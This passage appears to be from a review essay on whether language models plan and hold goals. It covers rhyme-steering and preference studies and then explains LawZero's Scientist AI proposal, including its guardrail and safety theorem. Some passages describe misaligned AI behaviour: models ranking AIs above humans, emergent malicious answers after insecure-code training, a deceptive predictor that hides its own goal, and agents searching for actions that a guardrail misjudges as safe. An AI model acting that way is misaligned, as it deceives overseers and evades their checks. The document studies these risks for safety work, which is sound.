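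In one example, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The steering changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

The researchers also removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model supply a new last word. If the model still tended to choose a word from the same rhyme family, the rest of the second line must have been leading to that rhyme. Every model chose such a word more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. Steering a model towards a different answer to a question also changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

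Maar and colleagues found evidence of planning in all the models they studied, though it was weaker in base models and small models. Training on prediction alone therefore seems to produce some planning, which later training often strengthens.

Researchers disagree about how much language models plan when they write couplets. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme in about 40% of couplets from the larger Qwen-3 models, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the changed lines didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original lines did, so Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning. Maar accepted weaker signs of preparation as evidence of planning.

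A model may also store information about a rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read information about the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, especially in larger models. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of continuations to the other rhyme. It had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Those models kept using the last word of the first line, so they didn't depend on the copy of the rhyme at the line break. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in their base and later-trained versions.

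Language models usually plan only a short distance ahead. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui could predict a token eight places ahead from a model's internal activity no better than from word frequencies. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also found that when Llama and Qwen models generated random samples, look-ahead fell sharply with distance but grew stronger as the models' own earlier outputs accumulated.

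Hanna and Ameisen suggest why training on prediction puts only weak pressure on models to plan. Suppose the real text says "an accountant" and a model predicts "a". Training penalises the mistake but then shows the model "an", so the mistake doesn't make the noun harder to predict. In reinforcement learning, the model might have to continue from its own "a" and receive a lower reward for the whole sentence, which puts more pressure on the model to plan.

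When a model writes, its predictions also become choices. A representation of "accountant" that helps the model predict someone else's sentence during training can make the word appear when the model is writing and receives its own output as input. The prediction then helps make itself true, as in the bank run. But ordinary prediction training doesn't reward the model for choosing words that would make the rest of its own text easier to predict. The planned rhyme also changes with the poem, so steering towards "rabbit" in one line doesn't imply that the model has a goal involving rabbits in the next.

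### Consistent preferences and their effect on behaviour

Some researchers argue that language models have developed more lasting preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Because models may favour whichever option comes first, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

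They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If x has an average utility one unit higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

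Larger models were more decisive and consistent. Mazeika and colleagues checked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. They also found that some AI assistants valued AIs above humans.

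This is evidence of an orderly ranking, but it doesn't show where the ranking came from or what it does. A novelist could answer 500 questions consistently as a character without sharing the character's values, and so could a good predictor of that character's answers. The assistants also had further training after learning to predict text, so their values need not come from prediction.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferences like these affect a model's work. They fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models that had been through later training. The functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, the researchers promised that a sponsor would fund a particular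 outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models compared the entries without seeing the promises.

| Difference between the prompts | How often the judges chose the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to do well, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
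| A harmful outcome, against no promised outcome | 40.5% |

Promising the models outcomes they preferred made no reliable difference to their work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A direct appeal improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models could do better and the judges could tell when they did. Promises of harmful outcomes made the work worse, so the models weren't simply ignoring the promises.

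The models may not have treated a promise in an imaginary competition as a real chance to affect the world. Preferences could also influence choices without influencing effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A consistent ranking can therefore predict some behaviour, but it isn't enough to show that a model will work to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

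Preferences can be less consistent in other settings. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments. All twelve were averse to risk, though to different degrees, and they rejected options that were worse in every respect. But their preferences changed across versions of the prompt in ways that no single stable utility function allows. Further training could also give a model a chosen attitude to risk.

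*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes what a model says it prefers from what it chooses when given real tasks. It criticises the focus on stated preferences and cites other work from 2026 that found only moderate coherence in models' choices. Mazeika's result therefore seems to be stronger evidence that models answer one set of questions consistently than that they have a goal that persists across different kinds of situation.

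### How later training selects a character

In recent accounts of chatbots, which extend the simulator view, a model learns from text to produce many characters, and later training makes one of them, usually a helpful assistant, the default. A small amount of training can change the character in unexpected ways. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a chatbot to write insecure code without warning the user also led it to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that the training taught the chatbot a habit of writing bad code and also made a malicious character more likely to appear.

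If a single underlying agent plays all the characters, its preferences should show in all of them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues looked for such preferences in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had the models choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted a utility function to the choices, and trained a simple program to predict each task's utility from the model's internal activity. For Gemma's assistant character, the program's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured utilities of tasks that weren't in its training data.

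The researchers then shifted Gemma's activity along the direction this program had found. The chance that the model would choose a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which way they pushed. The direction therefore helped control the choice, at least in this model.

The same direction tracked different preferences in other characters. Harmless tasks scored higher on it than harmful ones under the assistant, but this order reversed under an "evil" character. The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the program trained on the assistant predicted the evil character's preferences with a modest but positive correlation of 0.24. Shifting the evil character's activity in the favourable direction also made its open-ended answers more evil.

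So the characters seem to share some of the machinery that represents what they favour, and each uses it for different things. This resembles a predictor-scorer agent whose scorer can hold either "paperclips" or "cups", though Gilg and colleagues found that the characters don't all use exactly the same mechanism. They also found no clear set of preferences that persisted across characters. This is evidence against a single agent behind the characters, but it isn't decisive, because the experiments covered only a few characters and a particular kind of choice. A hidden goal that didn't affect those choices could have gone undetected.

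Later training could still give a chatbot a persistent goal by making the same character appear in nearly every context. In that case it would matter little to users that the underlying predictor could also produce other characters. The goal would persist for as long as the character did, and a prompt or further training that changed the character could change the goal too. (Bengio's Scientist AI would avoid this route by changing how the predictor learns from what people write.)

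### Measuring how much a goal helps to predict behaviour

One way to test whether a system has a goal is to see how much better one can predict it by assuming that it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, turns this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The measure has to allow for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly. For each level of success that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues construct the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, this behaviour gives action d in situation s a probability proportional to

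exp(β × E[U | d, s]),

where U is the proposed utility function and β determines how strongly the agent favours better actions. They choose the β that best predicts the agent's actual behaviour. MEG is the average logarithm of the probabilities this gives to the agent's actions, minus the average from guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is an equal chance of cheese on either side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%. Its goal-directedness towards cheese is

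0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores ln 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time and scores zero for the goal of finding cheese, but 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. The score therefore depends on which goals the observer considers. If the observer allowed any utility function of the situation and the action, every fixed rule would get the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah could give a twitching robot a utility function.

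The measure can also distinguish a persistent goal from one that depends on the text. Suppose a model continues letters from two people equally often, choosing paperclips over cups 80% of the time for one writer and 20% for the other. In the first writer's letters, it scores 0.19 for the goal of paperclips. Over all the letters together, it scores zero for that goal, because it chooses paperclips half the time. It scores 0.19 over all the letters if the utility function may depend on who is writing. A simulator with no goal of its own would show this pattern, and so would an agent that follows instructions. MacDermott and colleagues note that fully measuring an instruction-following agent requires including its instructions in the goal.

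Doubling every utility or adding a constant to each doesn't change MEG, and MEG is zero for a goal that the agent can't affect. But a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores the same as one that always finds it, because both are equally predictable from the cheese's position. MEG also can't always separate means from ends. If a factory agent can affect its reward only through a counter, its MEG for the counter's reading is at least as high as its MEG for the reward.

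MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms only in small-scale experiments. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure of goal-directedness for language models that accounts for each model's abilities, since a model may fail at a task because it lacks skill. They found that goal-directedness differed from performance and carried over between tasks.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model trained further after learning to predict text, on grids where it had to move to a goal square. Its moves were less accurate in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

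The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The model may have learned that keys usually matter in such puzzles, though an observer could have taken its behaviour for a goal of collecting keys.

The researchers found a rough map of the grid inside the model, including its own position and the goal square. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some apparent mistakes may have come from errors in the map. The model's internal activity contained more information about moves several steps ahead before it reasoned in words, and more about the next move afterwards. The model therefore represented a goal and planned towards it, but the researchers had supplied that goal in the prompt.

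## Scientist AI, a proposal for a predictor without goals

LawZero, a non-profit organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started in Montreal, wants to build a predictor called Scientist AI without training it to imitate people or using reinforcement learning. Bengio thinks both kinds of training can give a predictor goals that nobody specified. He thinks imitation can do this because a system that learns to write like people may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning can do it because it rewards a system for the effects of its outputs.

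*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first set out the proposal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes it in more detail and argues formally that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the intended predictor to the laws of physics, which determine how an apple falls whether the person asleep under the tree is good or bad.

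### What the predictor should learn

The predictor deals in statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Someone asks for the probability of a statement y given some context x, and the predictor returns a number Q(y | x). Training should bring this number close to

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records and P₀ is a prior, the probabilities before any data. Statisticians call Pₙ the Bayesian posterior. The prior covers causal models of the world and, like AIXI's, could favour models with short descriptions.

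Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the available computing power, but not on the answers' consequences. An honest predictor can still be wrong. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a prior this broad, so Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else. They don't specify its exact formula.

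### Recording who said what

Most text comes from people who were trying to persuade, please or sell something. Before training, LawZero would therefore rewrite the data in a step called epistemic contextualisation. Suppose the data include this sentence from a manager's letter:

- Before: "The factory must open by June, whatever it costs."
- After: "In a letter of 3 March 2026, the manager of a paperclip company wrote: 'The factory must open by June, whatever it costs.'"

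The rewritten sentence is true whether or not the factory must open by June. The predictor then has to explain why the manager wrote that it must. The manager may have promised a customer a delivery, or may want a promotion. In either case, the predictor's model includes the goal as a hypothesis about the manager.

The rewriting step treats nearly everything as a "communication act" of this kind. It reserves plain factual wording for direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements. The predictor may also use factual wording for hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes these hypotheses, and the predictor gives each a probability. Whenever a record reports that somebody claimed something, the Explainer must include among the possible explanations that the claim is true.

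Suppose the predictor gives a supplier's wire a 50% chance of being sound, and suppliers write "This wire won't snap" about 90% of sound wires and 60% of brittle ones. The chance that the supplier will write it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75%. Once the supplier has written it, the chance that the wire is sound is 0.45/0.75 = 60%. An ordinary language model learns only to predict what the supplier will write. Scientist AI should be able to give either probability, depending on how the question is worded.

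If a thousand websites copied the supplier's sentence, the predictor could attribute the repetition to copying, and the 60% would hardly change. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly argue that an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat would teach the predictor more about the people making the claims than about the Earth's shape. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites Anthropic's finding that models trained on text about undesirable behaviour became more likely to behave that way. LawZero argues that a predictor that learns to explain such text would have no incentive to imitate it.

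This depends on "the wire is sound" keeping its ordinary meaning inside the predictor. On many subjects, such as what people want, the data contain almost nothing except what people said. The predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as "an informed person would say X", much as the human simulator does in the vault example. Bengio and colleagues answer that one fact can explain measurements, translations, contradictions and claims by many people, so a compact model of the data should include it. They present this as an assumption that needs testing. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), an audience member asked Bengio which part might be hardest. He named drift in the meaning of these statements, which he said he couldn't completely rule out.

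The argument from compactness is strongest for subjects like wire, where broken paperclips eventually contradict a supplier's false claims. It is weakest when everyone shares the same mistake and no measurement contradicts them, because the mistake and the truth then explain the same records. The network could also contain knowledge it never expresses as statements. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves the problem of extracting such knowledge, and that their safety argument doesn't need a full solution. They specify what contextualisation must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

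### Keeping consequences out of training

The other main part of the proposal is consequence invariance, which means that the effects of the predictor's answers never influence how training changes or selects it. This is needed because better data wouldn't help if training rewarded the predictor for influencing people.

| Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Rewarding answers because they lead to outcomes somebody wants | Training the predictor to forecast what an answer would lead to |
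| Choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release | Choosing between them by how well they fit the existing data |
| Using the effects of released answers in the current training run | Recording those effects as ordinary data for a later run |
| Penalising a version because its answers would cause harm | Checking a finished predictor's answers for harm and withholding some |

The rule excludes training for good consequences as well as bad ones. It also excludes the population-based training that taught Krueger's small networks to make their own targets easier, and would stop a company from keeping whichever deployed forecaster had the best record.

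Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. They consider ways of relabelling the future that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and call training consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version the same way.

In one example, a marker starts near zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability, so if the predictor gives a 70% chance of a step to the right, the true chance becomes 70%. A predictor could use this to steer the marker to position 10, by forecasting "right" whenever the marker is below 10 and "left" whenever it is above.

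Swapping left and right is a permitted relabelling, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z).

An invariant predictor that gives 70% at −3 must give 30% at 3. A predictor that steers towards 10 would give a high probability at both, so it isn't invariant. But a predictor that always steers the marker back to zero is invariant, because its mirror image does the same thing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The protection depends on how many suitable relabellings exist, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many there would be for a realistic harm.

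They prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. They require this of the training process too, but not of every predictor along the way, since a half-trained network will make lopsided mistakes. They leave to future work how this formal property relates to the simpler rule in the table.

### Forecasts that allow for their own influence

A predictor that ignores its own influence will be wrong about the world in which people use it if publishing its forecasts can change that world, for example by starting a bank run. According to the critical post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself is philosophically difficult.

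LawZero's reply is that the predictor doesn't have to ignore its influence. Bengio and colleagues treat the release of an answer as an intervention, in Pearl's sense, and ask what would happen if the system released the number q. A number is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

For the bank whose depositors react to forecasts, both 5% and 90% meet this condition. A program outside the predictor, called the scaffold, chooses between them using a rule that people have written and checked, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm. If no number meets the condition, the scaffold can choose one that comes close. The predictor only answers "what if" questions, so training never rewards it for preferring calm to panic.

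This answers the objection in principle, but the predictor also needs good forecasts of how people will react to it, and no records of those reactions exist before its release. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases to the data, in which a forecast affects an outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these "what if" questions accurately is still an open problem. They also suggest choosing between consistent answers differently, by picking the one that commits least about the future, which avoids looking at consequences at all. For the bank, only the rule about harm, a small scorer that anybody can read, gives a clear reason to publish 5%.

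### A guardrail that uses the same predictor

The scaffold also decides whether to release an answer. The designers first describe a harmful event H in ordinary language. The predictor then estimates the probability p of H in two cases, one where the system releases the answer and one where it withholds it. The scaffold converts both estimates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold α or more.

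Suppose α is 0.5 and the chance of harm is 1% if the system withholds the answer. If releasing it would raise the chance to 3%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.12, so the scaffold withholds it. If releasing it would raise the chance only to 1.2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.18, so the scaffold releases it.

Ten releases like the second one could still be dangerous, because if their effects added up, the log-odds would rise by 1.84 and the chance of harm would reach 6%. Bengio and colleagues therefore need the further condition that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total increase below a limit over the whole period of use. The rule for single answers doesn't guarantee this, so somebody has to check or assume it for each use.

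### The safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than this limit, compared with withholding every answer. The probabilities in this definition come from the exact posterior, so a predictor that misses a hazard doesn't count as dangerous if the data contain no sign of that hazard.

The argument covers only harms that no single mistake could cause, such as escaping human control or gradually damaging many people's mental health. Because the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate harm before each release, the predictor could cause such a harm only by repeatedly underestimating the danger, in ways that fitted together. Training would penalise each underestimate.

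The proof groups predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the start of training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The bound holds because the dangerous share in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands can't be higher. If one predictor in a trillion is dangerous at first and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. But if training could multiply the share by a trillion, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

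| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the paper's model |
| Confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become rare | Proved, if training converges on the posterior |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if training can multiply the share only by a limited factor |
| R is very small | Plausibility argument |
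| C is small enough | Plausibility argument |
| Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning | Assumption, with supporting arguments |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough | Assumption to check for each use |

Consequence invariance doesn't appear in the proof of the bound. Its role is to make a small C plausible.

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

To illustrate why R should be small, Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 bad replies to each, and the guardrail would have to pass all 10,000. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio has used a similar calculation for the game of Go. If only one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about 100 moves, a random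 player has about a 10^−200 chance of making only good moves.

Errors in a real network are unlikely to be independent. A predictor that misunderstood one form of emotional manipulation might misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one predictor in a million had that flaw, R would be at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

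Instead of assuming independence, their appendix uses a geometric argument that treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with very many dimensions. Suppose there are a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter for some harm. If the direction were random, those 10,000 would account for 1% of the squared error on average. If the harm required them to account for at least 2%, the appendix's formula would put the chance of that below 10^−850. But according to the appendix, the result can fail if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes, because a band contains many predictors that differ in those directions. A shared misunderstanding that seldom affected the training data could be one example.

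### Whether training could find them anyway

Training could produce a dangerous predictor even if such predictors are rare at the start. Almost no random network plays Go well, but engineers routinely train networks that do by rewarding them for winning. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training has no corresponding reward for causing harm. It could favor dangerous predictors only if danger happened to accompany something it does reward, such as accuracy or coherence.

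Training a network only to predict might still give it goals. To predict people and other AI systems well, a network has to represent plans and deception, and language models already learn some planning from prediction alone. Hubinger's worst case is a network that has its own goal and predicts accurately so that training won't change it. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a network would still have to make coordinated errors about harm to achieve anything, and that these errors would be rare whatever their cause. They also require training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, so that errors on them always affect the loss.

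This helps against a predictor that often lies about harm, but less against one that would lie only in response to some rare event after release. Suppose the questions on which it lies carry a billionth of the weight in training, and each lie adds one unit of loss. Removing all the lies would then lower the loss by only a billionth of a unit. The argument against this predictor depends almost entirely on R and C being small in the bands with very low loss. Nobody can check this by sampling random networks, since practically none have a low loss.

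The theorem also doesn't cover a posterior that is itself malign. Christiano's simulated civilisations could make it so, because a prior that favours short causal models might give weight to theirs. Bengio and colleagues reply that anyone could find a hidden agent by asking the predictor for its explanations, and that a model containing a malicious agent would forecast the agent's harms, which would trigger the guardrail. This reply works for an agent in our world whose effects the model describes, but Christiano's civilisations could instead make their programs forecast a low chance of harm. A posterior that gave those programs enough weight would also assign harm a low probability, and the guardrail wouldn't trigger.

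The paper also has a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. If training converges on the posterior, and a guardrail using the posterior would be safe enough, then the trained system becomes safe in the limit. This result doesn't depend on C or R, but it doesn't cover predictors whose training stops before they converge.

### What LawZero has tested

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* reports no experiments, and its authors accept that nobody can directly calculate C or R. They propose training many predictors separately and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R isn't small, but finding none wouldn't prove that R is small. They also propose testing whether gradients or other quantities that guide training can identify predictors that behave dangerously. If so, C may be large. To test contextualisation,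 they suggest asking about the same claim in both kinds of wording and checking that the factual answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. In a spring 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the guarantees require training a network from scratch rather than adapting an existing language model. He still plans to begin with rough versions, including adapted models, to see whether honesty improves without a loss of ability. Success could show that the training method is useful, but the theorem wouldn't apply to those models.

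### Choosing experiments

Another objection is that an AI that can't run experiments will lose to one that can. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that their system doesn't seek new information. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, it averages their forecasts and doesn't look for evidence to decide between them.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that predicting from the available data and choosing what data to collect are separate problems, and that a good predictor helps with both. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One experiment has a 90% chance of success under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second, so its result would provide about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right. Another experiment has chances of 60% and 40%, so its result would provide only about 0.03 bits. The predictor supplies all these probabilities. A scaffold can then choose the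 more informative experiment, provided the guardrail doesn't predict that it will hurt anyone.

This is a good answer to the claim that the predictor must have goals of its own. But it means accepting that the whole system has a goal, since the scaffold ranks actions by how much information they yield, much as Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents do. The predictor may still choose what to compute, because the Explainer selects which hypotheses to consider. Bengio and colleagues also allow learned components to choose searches and other tools, but only if training defines success as a lower loss and not as an effect on the world. Their argument would not cover training the predictor itself on feedback from its own experiments.

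It is less clear whether such a system would keep up with the leading models. Bengio expects training to cost about as much as it does for current models, because it can use the same kinds of network and the same raw text. He also thinks that explicit reasoning about hypotheses might make the system more capable. But he told 80,000 Hours that an agent built this way would probably need as much computing power as the leading models, which is more than LawZero can afford on its own. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarises critics as saying that the approach may prove less technically solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter.

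### The predictor inside an agent

A guardrail needs less computing power, and LawZero would first use the predictor as one, to check the actions of other companies' agents. The agent still proposes actions, but Scientist AI estimates the chance that each will cause harm, and the scaffold blocks the risky ones. An agent that tried enough actions could find some that the predictor wrongly rated as safe. Bengio accepts that no guardrail will ever be perfect, but says it would help to withhold approval whenever the predictor's estimate is uncertain.

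His longer-term plan is to build the agent from the predictor as well. He told 80,000 Hours that an agent could choose actions using an honest predictor's estimates of how likely each one is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal. This design connects Armstrong's oracle to a program that picks actions, and adds a safety condition. Bengio wants one network to propose actions and estimate their harm, with training that avoids optimizing the choice of actions too strongly where those estimates are unreliable. He believes similar mathematics will show that such an agent is safe, but the 2026 paper doesn't cover it.

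Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees concern goals that arise inside the predictor, and don't prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent. An engineer could ask the predictor for the chance that each available action will lead to 1,000 paperclips, and write a program that takes the action with the highest chance. The predictor could be honest and have no goal of its own, but if the engineer didn't also ask about harm, the program would take that action even if the predictor would have forecast a disaster.
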